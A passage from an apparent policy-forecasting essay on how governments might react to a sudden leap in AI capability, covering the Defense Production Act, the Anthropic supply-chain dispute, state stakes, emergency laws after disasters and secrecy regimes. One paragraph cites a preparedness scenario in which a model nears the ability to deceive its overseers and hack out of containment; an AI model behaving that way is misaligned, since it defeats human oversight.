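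It is much less clear whether the Act could force an AI company to remove limits on how customers use its model. Some experts told the AP that such a use would be unprecedented. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the wording of the law is ambiguous. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is about a real threat to use the Act. An order for the model that other customers already buy would look fairly ordinary, but an order to retrain the model without its limits would demand something the company doesn't sell. The rules under the Act let a supplier refuse an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.

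The Act might not be in force when a leap comes. In September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that it was due to expire in December 2026. Trump had said that this Act and other existing laws were enough to deal with threats from AI. Congress has renewed the Act dozens of times since 1950, so a long lapse seems unlikely. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" to subsidize industries they favoured. Anyone who expects soft nationalization would probably see that history as evidence for their view.

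### RCA, AT&T and Intel

The founding of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) may be the closest historical match. In early 1919 General Electric was about to sell powerful new radio transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi companies, which already led the world in long-distance radio. The US Navy had run the country's commercial stations during the war, and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had asked Congress to make radio a permanent naval monopoly. A House committee shelved the bill that January.

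In April Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper persuaded General Electric to call off the sale and set up an American radio company. General Electric bought out Marconi's American subsidiary and founded RCA in October. Only US citizens could be directors, foreigners could hold no more than a fifth of the shares, and a government representative could attend board meetings without a vote. The Navy owned no shares, but it got most of what it wanted through persuasion, a few months after Congress had refused to give it ownership.

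But the Navy's influence did not keep growing. RCA soon made most of its money from broadcasting and home radio sets, which the admirals had not planned for. In 1932 the government made General Electric give up its stake in RCA to settle an antitrust case. RCA's history is good evidence that a state can shape a new industry without owning it, but it only weakly supports the idea that each step leads to another.

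State control did accumulate over the telephone company AT&T. In 1913, to avoid an antitrust case, AT&T promised to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without approval. From 1934, a federal commission regulated its interstate rates. In 1949, the Justice Department sued to make it sell Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military systems and for running the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, pressed for a settlement.

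Under the consent decree of January 1956, a court-enforceable settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric. In return it had to stay out of nearly every business except regulated communications and government work, and to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without royalties. AT&T's researchers had invented the transistor, yet the company could not enter the commercial computer business. Without owning a share, the state had set limits on the country's leading private laboratory. But this took 43 years, and the decree came eight years after the transistor, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a sudden leap.

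In August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies, and then met him. About two weeks after the demand, on 22 August, Intel announced that the US government would buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories.

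The US government has billions of dollars in Intel but little formal say in the company, whereas the Navy had a representative in RCA's boardroom without holding a financial stake. A forecaster who measured state control by the size of the stake would wrongly conclude that the state had more control over Intel. Intel was also struggling when the government stepped in, and an AI company that had just made a leap would be harder to pressure with grants that had not yet been paid.

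### The Department of War and Anthropic

The fullest test of these levers on a frontier developer began as a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

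On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, pointed out that these threats contradict each other. Using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, not the danger to it that the label implied.

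Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. By then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating with Amodei by email and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

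Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures within weeks and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also found that the law at issue in the California case, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott anyone. Anthropic had also cited the 1952 steel seizure case to argue that the president had no authority for his order to the agencies. Lin rejected that claim, and she noted that the department remains free to choose another supplier.

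The company did worse in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions.

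All AI developers shape their models through training, so this reading would let the government use the law against almost any of them. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case.

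The full court had not decided by late November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Huamani (*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026) explains that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. Congress could also step in. Senator Mark Kelly said in March that he was working with colleagues to address the dispute in the next defence authorization bill (Brookings, *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World*, 2026).

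The dispute shows that the government can put heavy pressure on a company and still may gain little control over it. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic still kept its restrictions, and the department ended up without the model it wanted. A company that cared more about government business, or had less money, might have given in. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the pressure may have worked better on Anthropic's competitors.

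The dispute also began over contract terms, without any leap in capability. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The model's greater capability made the government want access to it, even while fighting Anthropic in court.

### Shares in AI companies

In 2026 the idea of the government owning shares in companies spread from chips and steel to AI. Senior administration officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about "partnerships" that would give the government shares or part of the profits, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own 50% of the largest AI companies, and R Street describes Trump as an ally of that idea. As far as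 the public record shows, these are still proposals, and Sanders's plan would need an act of Congress. His 50% is one share short of a majority, which the Manifold question would count as hard nationalization.

R Street opposes all of this. It argues that even a minority stake lets politicians interfere in a company's decisions, which leads to stagnation and favouritism. It cites three European companies, starting with Deutsche Telekom. Germany privatized the company in 1996 but kept a large stake, which R Street blames for the country's slow broadband. With the state behind it, the company lobbied to protect its old copper network instead of building a new one. R Street contrasts this with Scandinavia, where broadband spread faster. But the Norwegian state owned more than half of Telenor, Norway's main telephone company, and the Swedish state was the largest shareholder in Telia. BT in Britain,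 fully private since the 1990s, was also slow to replace its copper with fibre. Deutsche Telekom's past as a monopoly probably explains more of the German delay than the state's stake does.

R Street concedes that its second case, the aircraft maker Airbus, is mixed. Governments set up Airbus to compete with Boeing, and it did. R Street blames state ownership for the 2006 crisis over the A380 airliner, whose delay of more than two years cost the parent company an initial $7 billion. The French president and the German chancellor then bargained over which country would lose jobs, and the chief executive called political interference "a poison". Politicians did interfere, but Boeing, which had no government shareholder, delivered its 787 more than three years late, and Airbus has delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year since 2019.

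The last case, Renault, is more about control than damage. In April 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker from 15% to almost 20%. It used the extra votes to block a resolution that would have kept one vote for each share, which secured it double voting rights as a long-term shareholder. R Street shows that a minority shareholder with the power to write laws can overrule a board. It does not show that Renault built worse cars or lost money as a result. In December 2015 the government also agreed to limit its votes on most matters.

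R Street also treats ordinary minority stakes and "golden shares" as the same thing. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and has used it to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The government's ordinary shares in Intel carry no such veto. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a release or a move abroad, so it would be a much bigger step towards control than the 5% stake OpenAI offered, unless that stake came with similar rights.

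The three cases are therefore better evidence that stakes can give governments control than that stakes ruin companies. R Street also cites OECD research on state-owned enterprises, which found poor performance and political interference in many countries, but mostly in firms that states control outright. A forecast depends more on whether officials believe that stakes do harm than on whether they actually do. David Sacks, whom R Street calls Trump's AI czar, has warned that nationalizing AI would cause companies and government to merge faster, but the Trump administration acquired stakes or golden shares in about a dozen companies in a year.

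### What would count against this view

Almost any government action towards an AI company could count as a step towards soft nationalization. Cheng and Katzke's list of levers even includes majority ownership and full acquisition, and in one of their scenarios the government buys a biotech startup because its AI has made bioweapons easy to design. If using any lever on the list confirms the view, a complete takeover would confirm it too.

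The list is also so long that the forecast is too easy to fulfill. Suppose the government has a 20% chance of using each of the thirteen sets of levers in a given period, and the chances are independent. The probability that it uses at least one is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 95%. The probability that it uses at least three is only about 50%. The chances are not actually independent, but a forecast that specifies how many levers the government will use is still more likely to be wrong than a forecast that it will do something.

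A version that could fail might predict that, two years after a sudden leap, the US government will have at least three binding powers over the leading developer that it lacked before, while owning less than half of it. Several observations would count against this:

- The government buys or seizes a majority of the company, or moves its work into a state laboratory. That would support the takeover view.
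- Two years pass and officials have obtained only voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026.
- The government uses its levers, but the company refuses to comply and goes on developing and selling its models as before.
- Officials gain new powers and then lose or abandon them, so that the total does not rise.

The American record so far gives some support to the last two, because the US government has been willing to try many forms of control but has kept few of them. The Biden administration's reporting requirement lasted about a year, the June export order lasted eighteen days, and a judge blocked the boycott of Anthropic within weeks. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude has lasted longer, and so has Hegseth's instruction to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

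## The view that a shock will bring emergency rules

Gradual regulation takes years, but governments have sometimes written sweeping rules within weeks of a disaster. The United States enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut down less than a week after the accident at Fukushima. People who expect emergency regulation of AI assume that a sudden leap, or an accident soon after it, would have a similar effect. Political scientists have studied such reactions since the 1980s and have found many disasters that changed no laws.

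### How a disaster becomes a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon noticed that officials often have a solution before they have a problem. He described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that run mostly separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for decades while officials worry about a different problem and the public mood favours action on neither. Large changes become possible when the streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open one by drawing attention to a problem. But if nobody has a workable proposal ready, or leaders see nothing to gain, the window closes without a law. If Kingdon is right, the contents of an emergency law should be easier to predict than its timing, because most of the text will already exist.

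Kingdon called these disasters "focusing events" but defined them loosely. Thomas Birkland later gave the term a stricter meaning, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) applied to COVID-19 in *During Disaster*. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so an industry has little chance to prepare its defence before people are angry. Birkland speaks only of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

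*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated debate. What happened next depended on who was already organized. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for prevention, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress mostly discussed relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 had an obvious culprit, and television showed the dead seabirds. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, though the resulting law still took seventeen months. The harm from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 was invisible and disputed, and both sides of the nuclear power debate were already well organized, so they argued over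 how dangerous the accident had been.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) tries to explain why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. In its account, a small circle of officials, companies and specialists usually runs a policy area, and outsiders leave them alone as long as the area has a good reputation. Once that reputation worsens, opponents take the issue to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. A shock may speed up the collapse without having caused it. For example, American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. On this theory, the size of the response depends more on how much pressure had built up beforehand than on the size of the shock.

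School shootings are the standard American example of events that draw attention but don't lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such bitterly contested issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, and four months later the Senate voted down wider background checks for gun buyers. New Zealand, by contrast, banned most semi-automatic weapons 26 days after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that change tends to follow repeated experience of the same problem. If this applies to AI, a third or fourth serious incident would be more likely to produce a law than the first.

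### September 2001

The attacks of 11 September fit Birkland's definition almost perfectly. About a week later the Bush administration was circulating a draft of what became the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to tap phones, obtain records and share intelligence with the police. The Senate passed the final version by 98 votes to 1, and President Bush signed it on 26 October. The government could move this fast partly because the Justice Department had asked for several of these powers before. Congress had refused some of them after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

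A proposal to tighten airport security was also pending before the September 11 attacks, but Congress went well beyond it. Airlines had been hiring private companies to screen passengers. In 1997 a presidential commission recommended that the government certify those companies, and the aviation regulator still had not issued the final rule when the attacks came. On 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks, Bush signed a law creating a federal agency to do the screening. Its employees took over at nearly every commercial airport within a year. A forecaster who relied on the pending rule would have correctly expected new rules on passenger screening but badly underestimated how far the government would go.

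The airlines were mostly glad to hand over a job that cost them money and exposed them to lawsuits. An AI company would have much more to lose from a federal takeover of its testing or releases, and so more reason to fight one.

### COVID-19

The pandemic is the best case for studying many states at once, because nearly all of them faced the same threat within a few months. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 180 states from 1 January to 12 June 2020. Of these, 101 declared a state of emergency, which lets a government act faster and suspend some ordinary rights. Italy was first, on 31 January, the day after the World Health Organization declared an international health emergency. Nearly all the others followed between early March and early April. According to the University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during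 the first wave*, governments declared about as many emergencies in those six months as in all of 2010 to 2019.

The number of deaths in a country did not predict whether its government would declare an emergency, and fifty states did so before anyone there had died of the disease. Lundgren and colleagues found that governments were more likely to declare one when others in their region had done so. Declarations were common in Latin America and almost absent in South Asia. The strongest predictor was the type of government, with weak democracies declaring emergencies most often. Dictatorships already had the powers they wanted, and leaders of strong democracies had more to fear from voters and parliaments. Trinidad and Tobago, with stronger democratic institutions than most of its region, declined to declare an emergency, and its prime minister said it would only add to police powers and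 reduce citizens' rights. States that had prepared better for a pandemic seemed somewhat less likely to declare an emergency, but this result was not statistically significant.

Declarations are only one measure of how governments reacted. Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, recorded school closures, travel bans, testing and other policies in more than 180 countries. Most governments reached a high level of response within the same two weeks in mid-March, usually before their country's tenth death and often before its tenth recorded case. Hale and colleagues suggest that governments may have been watching one another.

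If so, the 180 states are not 180 separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group and ρ measures how alike its members' decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Lundgren and colleagues used seven regions, so m is about 26. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 180 states would provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. That is still many more independent cases than most reference classes for AI contain.

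The base rate also depends on what counts as emergency rules. About 56% of the states declared an emergency, but many of the rest imposed harsh restrictions without declaring one. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset and Codebook* (2023) lists 14 of 47 jurisdictions as having declared no emergency, including China and the United Kingdom, which both confined people to their homes. According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency*, Czechia and Germany passed new laws for the pandemic, while Latvia and Portugal invoked emergency clauses in their constitutions.

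The US Congress passed its first COVID-19 law, worth $8.3 billion, on 6 March 2020, two days after members had introduced the bill. It passed a $2 trillion relief package three weeks later. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven COVID-19 laws by the autumn and noted that all of them dealt with the crisis at hand and none changed institutions to prevent the next pandemic. They also concluded that COVID-19 was not really a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it spread over weeks, struck everywhere, and health officials learned of it before the public did. A threat can therefore lead to many new laws without meeting most of Birkland's definition, at least when it is already making many people seriously ill.

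### The same accident, different rules

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Five months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors, undoing most of a phase-out that a centre-left government had made law. Within days of the accident it suspended the extension. It took eight reactors out of service immediately and set 2022 as the closing date for the rest. The British government commissioned a review, which concluded that such an event was extremely unlikely in northern Europe, and the government continued planning new reactors. These responses had little to do with how much each country needed nuclear power. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013) point out in *Climate policies after Fukushima* that Japan planned to give up nuclear power even though it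 seemed to need it most, while Britain, which seemed to need it least, did not.

Most other countries behaved more like Britain. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, name only Japan and Germany as major exceptions among the nuclear producers. American and French officials treated the Fukushima accident as a technical problem that better safety equipment could solve. *The Fukushima Explosion and Comparative Nuclear Energy Policy* lists India, the United States and France among the countries that made no major change, and Italy, Taiwan and Switzerland among those that did. Italy had no working reactors to close, but its voters rejected a plan to build new ones.

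Germany differed in several ways that a forecaster could have checked before the accident. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and protest groups were ready to mobilize them. The previous decade's phase-out law was a finished proposal. Hoffman and Durlak add that a renewable energy industry was eager to replace the reactors, and that a government-appointed ethics commission firmly supported closure. The timing of elections also mattered. Two German states voted sixteen days after the accident, and nearly half of voters there called energy the most important issue, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*. In one of them, Baden-Württemberg, Merkel's party lost power after 58 years and the Greens won their first state premiership.

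An approaching election doesn't always make governments act faster. Lundgren and colleagues cite a study which found that, in countries with Western-style constitutions, governments were less likely to declare an emergency after terrorist attacks in election years. The effect presumably depends on whether voters want the measure.

Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, compared twelve democracies over two years. They suggest that a shock is most likely to change policy when protest is intense, agrees with public opinion and has a major party's support, and that protest grows most easily out of an existing debate. They rightly offer these as hypotheses for later research, since it is easy to find an explanation that fits twelve countries and one accident. But a forecaster can at least look for these conditions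 in advance.

In a Japanese government poll in August 2012, nearly half of respondents wanted to end nuclear power by 2030. In September, ministers announced a plan to close all the nuclear plants during the 2030s, but the cabinet never fully approved it. A more pro-nuclear party won the election that December and dropped the plan. *Japan’s 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* attributes the reversal to campaigners' failure to turn public pressure into votes.

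### Whether emergency powers shrink again

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its old size. People call this the ratchet. Higgs, who studied mainly the two world wars and the Depression in the United States, thought this happened because new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, courts accept powers that later governments can cite as precedent, and the public gets used to a larger state.

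Emergency rules can long outlast the shock that prompted them, as many of the American measures of 2001 did. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. It did end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and a few other powers lapsed in 2020. Federal officers still screen airport passengers. The national emergency that Bush declared three days after the September 11 attacks also remains in force, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year for more than two decades.

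COVID-19 gives weaker evidence that emergency measures last. Hale and colleagues show that about 80% of countries had loosened their workplace closures by the end of 2020, although half of those had tightened them again. Nearly all such restrictions have since ended. US federal spending rose from about 21% of GDP in 2019 to 31% in 2020 and was about 23% in 2024, so roughly a fifth of the increase remained. Even that overstates the pandemic's lasting effect, because an ageing population and higher interest rates would have raised spending anyway.

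A few governments held on to their emergency powers. In 2022 Hungary replaced its pandemic emergency with one that cited the war in Ukraine. Egypt was already under a state of emergency when the pandemic began, and Lundgren and colleagues cite research on how emergency rule had become routine there. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy agrees that emergency powers raise the risk of a permanent shift of power to the executive, but says that using them is not in itself a sign of abuse.

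After Fukushima, Japan created a nuclear safety regulator separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the regulator outlived the plan to close the plants. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, and its closures lasted because a reactor is hard to restart once its owner has begun to dismantle it. Emergency measures therefore seem to last when they create an organization or destroy something that is hard to rebuild, and to fade when they burden people every day. A new federal AI inspectorate would probably outlast a ban on releasing models, which customers and companies would press the government to lift.

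### A leap in AI as the shock

A leap in AI capability without an accident is a poor focusing event. It may be sudden, but the harm is only a possibility, it threatens no particular town or group, and the developer knows about it before the public does. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes such a scenario, in which a company's new model speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Internal tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to hack its way out of the systems that contain it. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which officials to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. This could be the most dangerous moment in the development of AI, but there would be no visible damage for the news to report.

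A government can act on a threat before anyone at home has been harmed. DeLeo and colleagues compared disease outbreaks with mentions in the *Congressional Record*. About eight more human cases of bird flu worldwide were associated with about a third more mentions, while some 1,500 more cases in the 2014 Ebola epidemic had no statistically significant effect. In December 2005, before any American had caught bird flu, Congress provided $3.8 billion to prepare for a pandemic and shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits. Officials also ordered Anthropic to cut off its newest models in June 2026, although no one had been harmed. But the bird flu measures gave companies money and legal protection. Restricting a powerful industry over a danger that has not yet harmed anyone is much harder, and even the fifty governments that declared COVID-19 emergencies before a local death had seen people die elsewhere.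 An AI disaster in one country could likewise lead many others to adopt rules.

The US government could respond without a new law, for example by using the Defense Production Act or export controls. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, and this power might extend to data centres. Agencies can also issue a new rule without the usual public comment if they have good cause.

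The courts may not accept such improvisation for long. In November 2021 the workplace safety agency used an emergency power to require vaccination or weekly tests at large employers, covering about 84 million workers. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later because Congress had not clearly authorized it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a series of rulings that have narrowed what agencies may do under old laws, while the government has been cutting its expert staff. A ruling of June 2026 also gave presidents more control over agencies that used to be independent. A president could therefore get agencies to issue an emergency AI rule more quickly than before, but the rule's legal basis might be weaker.

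A ruling may come too late to undo the measure, as with a seized company. In 2013 a German court found that the order closing one nuclear plant after Fukushima was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the owner a proper hearing. By then parliament had permanently closed the plant.

Officials also lack information. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers (November 2025), warns that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise, and that the government depends on voluntary reports that companies will have less reason to give as disclosure becomes more costly. It recommends protection for whistleblowers, a plan for compulsory testing if the voluntary system fails, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends placing government inspectors inside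 the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants, along with a staffed hotline and regular drills. It also notes that the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risks.

Egan and colleagues want officials to draft their responses before a crisis, so that policy can change quickly without being clumsy. If Kingdon is right, such drafts would also help determine what the government does. One candidate is a bipartisan Senate framework from 2024, which proposed licences for AI systems above a certain amount of computing power. It is reasonable to expect something like it after a disaster. The Patriot Act similarly drew on powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years.

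Egan and colleagues also fear that an AI disaster would set the technology back for decades, as they say Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. Hoffman and Durlak's figures only partly support this. Work on new reactors around the world peaked between 1968 and 1978 and was falling well before Chernobyl in 1986. AI has far more money and many more customers than nuclear power had in the late 1970s, so a single accident would probably do less to stop it.

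A forecaster can account for this by estimating the chance of emergency rules separately with and without visible harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leap causes visible harm within a year, a 60% chance of emergency rules if it does, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 28.5%. If the chance of visible harm is 60% instead and the other two estimates stay the same, the overall probability is 42%. Two forecasters might therefore disagree mostly about the technology, and research into past legislation would not resolve that disagreement.

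## The view that states will turn to secrecy

When a new technology depends mainly on an idea, a government can respond by trying to stop the people who have the idea from sharing it, which doesn't require buying a company or building anything. A secrecy order costs very little to issue, and officials can withdraw it if the idea turns out to be harmless. People who expect secrecy therefore expect it early, before anyone has drafted a law or found money for a crash programme. Their argument is strongest when the leap comes from a new method, which a researcher might explain in a few pages, and weaker when it comes from a bigger data centre, because there is less to hide.

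A government can also hide its own reaction, so forecasters probably undercount secrecy. Suppose a forecaster studies twenty past leaps and finds public secrecy measures in three of them and no government reaction in ten. If two of those ten governments actually acted in secret, the rate of secrecy rises from 15% to 25%, and the rate of inaction falls from 50% to 40%. But a forecaster should have some evidence, such as a leak, a lawsuit or an opened archive, before changing the count, because it is too easy to assume that a missing reaction was a hidden one.

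### The physicists and the Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists, before any government asked for it. Early in 1939, a few weeks after news of fission reached America, Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions so that Germany could not use them. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. That spring it published evidence that a splitting uranium nucleus releases several neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. The Americans then published too. By the end of the year, physicists had written about a hundred papers on fission.

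The second attempt went better, because by then Europe was at war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that Szilard held back one of his papers in February 1940. Physicists also withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. The German project also had far less money than the American one, so the graphite paper alone would probably not have given Germany a bomb. By the summer of 1940 American journals were sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which asked authors to delay publication, though no law required journals or authors to cooperate.

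In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from this that they were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Spies supplied much of the other information the Soviets obtained about the project, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design.

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Act made all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from its creation, even if someone outside government works it out. The Act also cut Britain off from this information, although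 Britain had helped build the bomb. The British government decided within months to build its own and tested it in 1952.

The voluntary system was in place about eighteen months after the discovery of fission, but the law took more than seven years. A forecaster who had waited for the law would have missed the period when secrecy against Germany mattered most.

### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions of every kind, but only once somebody tries to patent them. The patent office shows the relevant agencies any application that might matter for defence. If the government thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", it can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret until it withdraws the order, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) explains. An inventor who reveals the invention anyway can lose the patent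 and go to prison for up to two years. A 1917 law allowed such orders only "until the end of the war", according to Cliffipedia's *Invention Secrecy Act*. Under the 1951 law, officials must renew an order each year to keep it in force, and the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reports that they renew most orders.

According to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024. In the previous twelve months the government had imposed 356 new orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, and had withdrawn 40. The Navy and the Air Force asked for 281 of these new orders, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked for two. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* puts the total for 2025 at 6,543.

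Most of these orders cover inventions that the government helped fund. Orders on private inventions in which it has no stake, known as "John Doe" orders, are much rarer. There were 39 new ones in 2017 and 18 in 2025, according to the same video. The patent office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year, so the 2025 count implies a base rate of about one in 33,000. The rate must be far higher for sensitive inventions, such as new ciphers. But the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) points out, so nobody outside it can calculate that rate.

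In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied how such orders affect later invention. During the Second World War the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, mostly in war-related fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the orders, both in the fields where they had received them and in other fields. Companies moved their patenting away from the fields with orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back the sale of products based on the inventions and made it harder for other inventors to build on them.

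Gross also found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. This doesn't show that they kept it from the enemy, who had spies and captured equipment. A fall in military demand after 1945 could also explain some of the shift in patenting. Still, the study suggests that even a short period of secrecy can slow a field for fifteen years, an effect that officials are unlikely to notice when they sign the order.

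The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 would have little effect on a leading AI company. The Act lets the government impose secrecy orders on patent applications, but the company can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent.

### Ciphers and bird flu

Cryptography was almost entirely government work until university researchers took it up in the mid-1970s. In April 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida's university protested and newspapers covered the dispute. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the other in October. The NSA then asked researchers to send it their papers before publication, and some agreed.

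A British case from the same years shows how little secrecy may achieve even when nothing leaks. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The agency kept his method secret until 1997, but three researchers in Massachusetts independently found it in 1977 and published it. It went on to protect much of the internet.

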